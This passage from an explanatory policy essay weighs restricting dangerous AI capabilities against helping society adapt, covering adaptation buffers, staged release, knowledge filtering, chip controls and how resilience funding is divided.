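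Supporters of societal adaptation doubt that developers can hold capabilities back for long. Bernardi and colleagues also object that limits on the development and spread of AI systems block beneficial uses, but they present adaptation as a complement to such limits.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that adaptation is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep advanced AI away from all dangerous people. She proposes that society use "adaptation buffers" to prepare. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview, describes these buffers as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability.

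The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also considers how much effort it takes to stop a technology from spreading. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce nonproliferation because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. A downloaded model has no comparable ingredient that inspectors could count.

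A temporary restriction can serve both sides of this argument. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that developers often won't be able to restrict the most dangerous capabilities permanently, and recommends staged release and early access for defenders to give them time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues that societies have only a short time to prepare while the threats are still fairly limited. It adds that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI. In practice, the choice is often how to divide effort between extending the delay and using it to prepare.

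### What do they disagree about in fact?

The groups disagree partly over values, such as how much freedom to give up for security, and partly over facts that further evidence could settle.

Researchers disagree about how well removing dangerous knowledge works in the most capable models. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different methods, because Shah and colleagues were writing about unlearning, four months before the *Deep Ignorance* experiments gave much better results for filtering. It is still unclear whether filtering works as well in leading models and how much it hinders defenders.

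Another factor is how soon attackers can find a substitute. A hospital group that needs six months to replace vulnerable equipment would finish in time at the 12-month end of the range, but not at the three-month end. These figures compare models' abilities, and an attacker may need longer to find a suitable model, run it and turn it into a working attack.

The experts also disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck that governments could control. The Federation of American Scientists argues that restrictions on advanced chips can limit the capabilities and spread of leading models. Commey replies, in effect, that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Both can be right, in which case chip controls could allow more time to adapt but wouldn't remove the need to do so.

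The claim that adaptation works may be the least certain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The case for prioritizing adaptation is therefore stronger for cyberattacks, where a patch can fix a known flaw, than for engineered diseases. In biology, restricting a capability for longer may be more useful, because a vaccine can take months or years to reach people.

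### How is the money divided now?

There seems to be no public breakdown of how much money or how many staff go to capability removal, access controls, patches and the protection of likely victims. The figures that do exist are mostly announcements. Bengio, Clare and colleagues listed these in February 2026:

| Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience |
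| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Projects to safeguard societal systems |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research and education, including ways to mark AI-generated media |

The first pledge is so large that a total is almost meaningless. If one per cent of it went to resilience, that would be $250 million, more than three times the other four combined. Much of the rest has little to do with misuse. OpenAI has since announced $1 billion for frontline defenders, but part of that is access to its own products.

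Bengio, Clare and colleagues contrast the known resilience funding with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. AI companies attract far more money for building models than these funders have clearly set aside for resilience. But the comparison doesn't show whether resilience is underfunded relative to other safeguards, because the list of funding doesn't include developers' spending on filters, vetting and security.

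A fair count of spending would also be hard to make. A hospital that replaces old computers is protecting itself against AI-assisted attacks, but it will record the purchase as ordinary equipment. Engineers who secure a model's weights protect the company's trade secrets as well as the public. Depending on what an analyst includes, society's defences could look either badly neglected or much better funded than developers' safeguards.

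Even a complete breakdown of spending wouldn't show whether the money was divided well. Under the budget rule, a small share for hospital backups is too small only if another million dollars spent there would reduce expected harm more than another million spent on filters. To find out, a funder would have to pay for some of each and compare how much each reduced expected harm.
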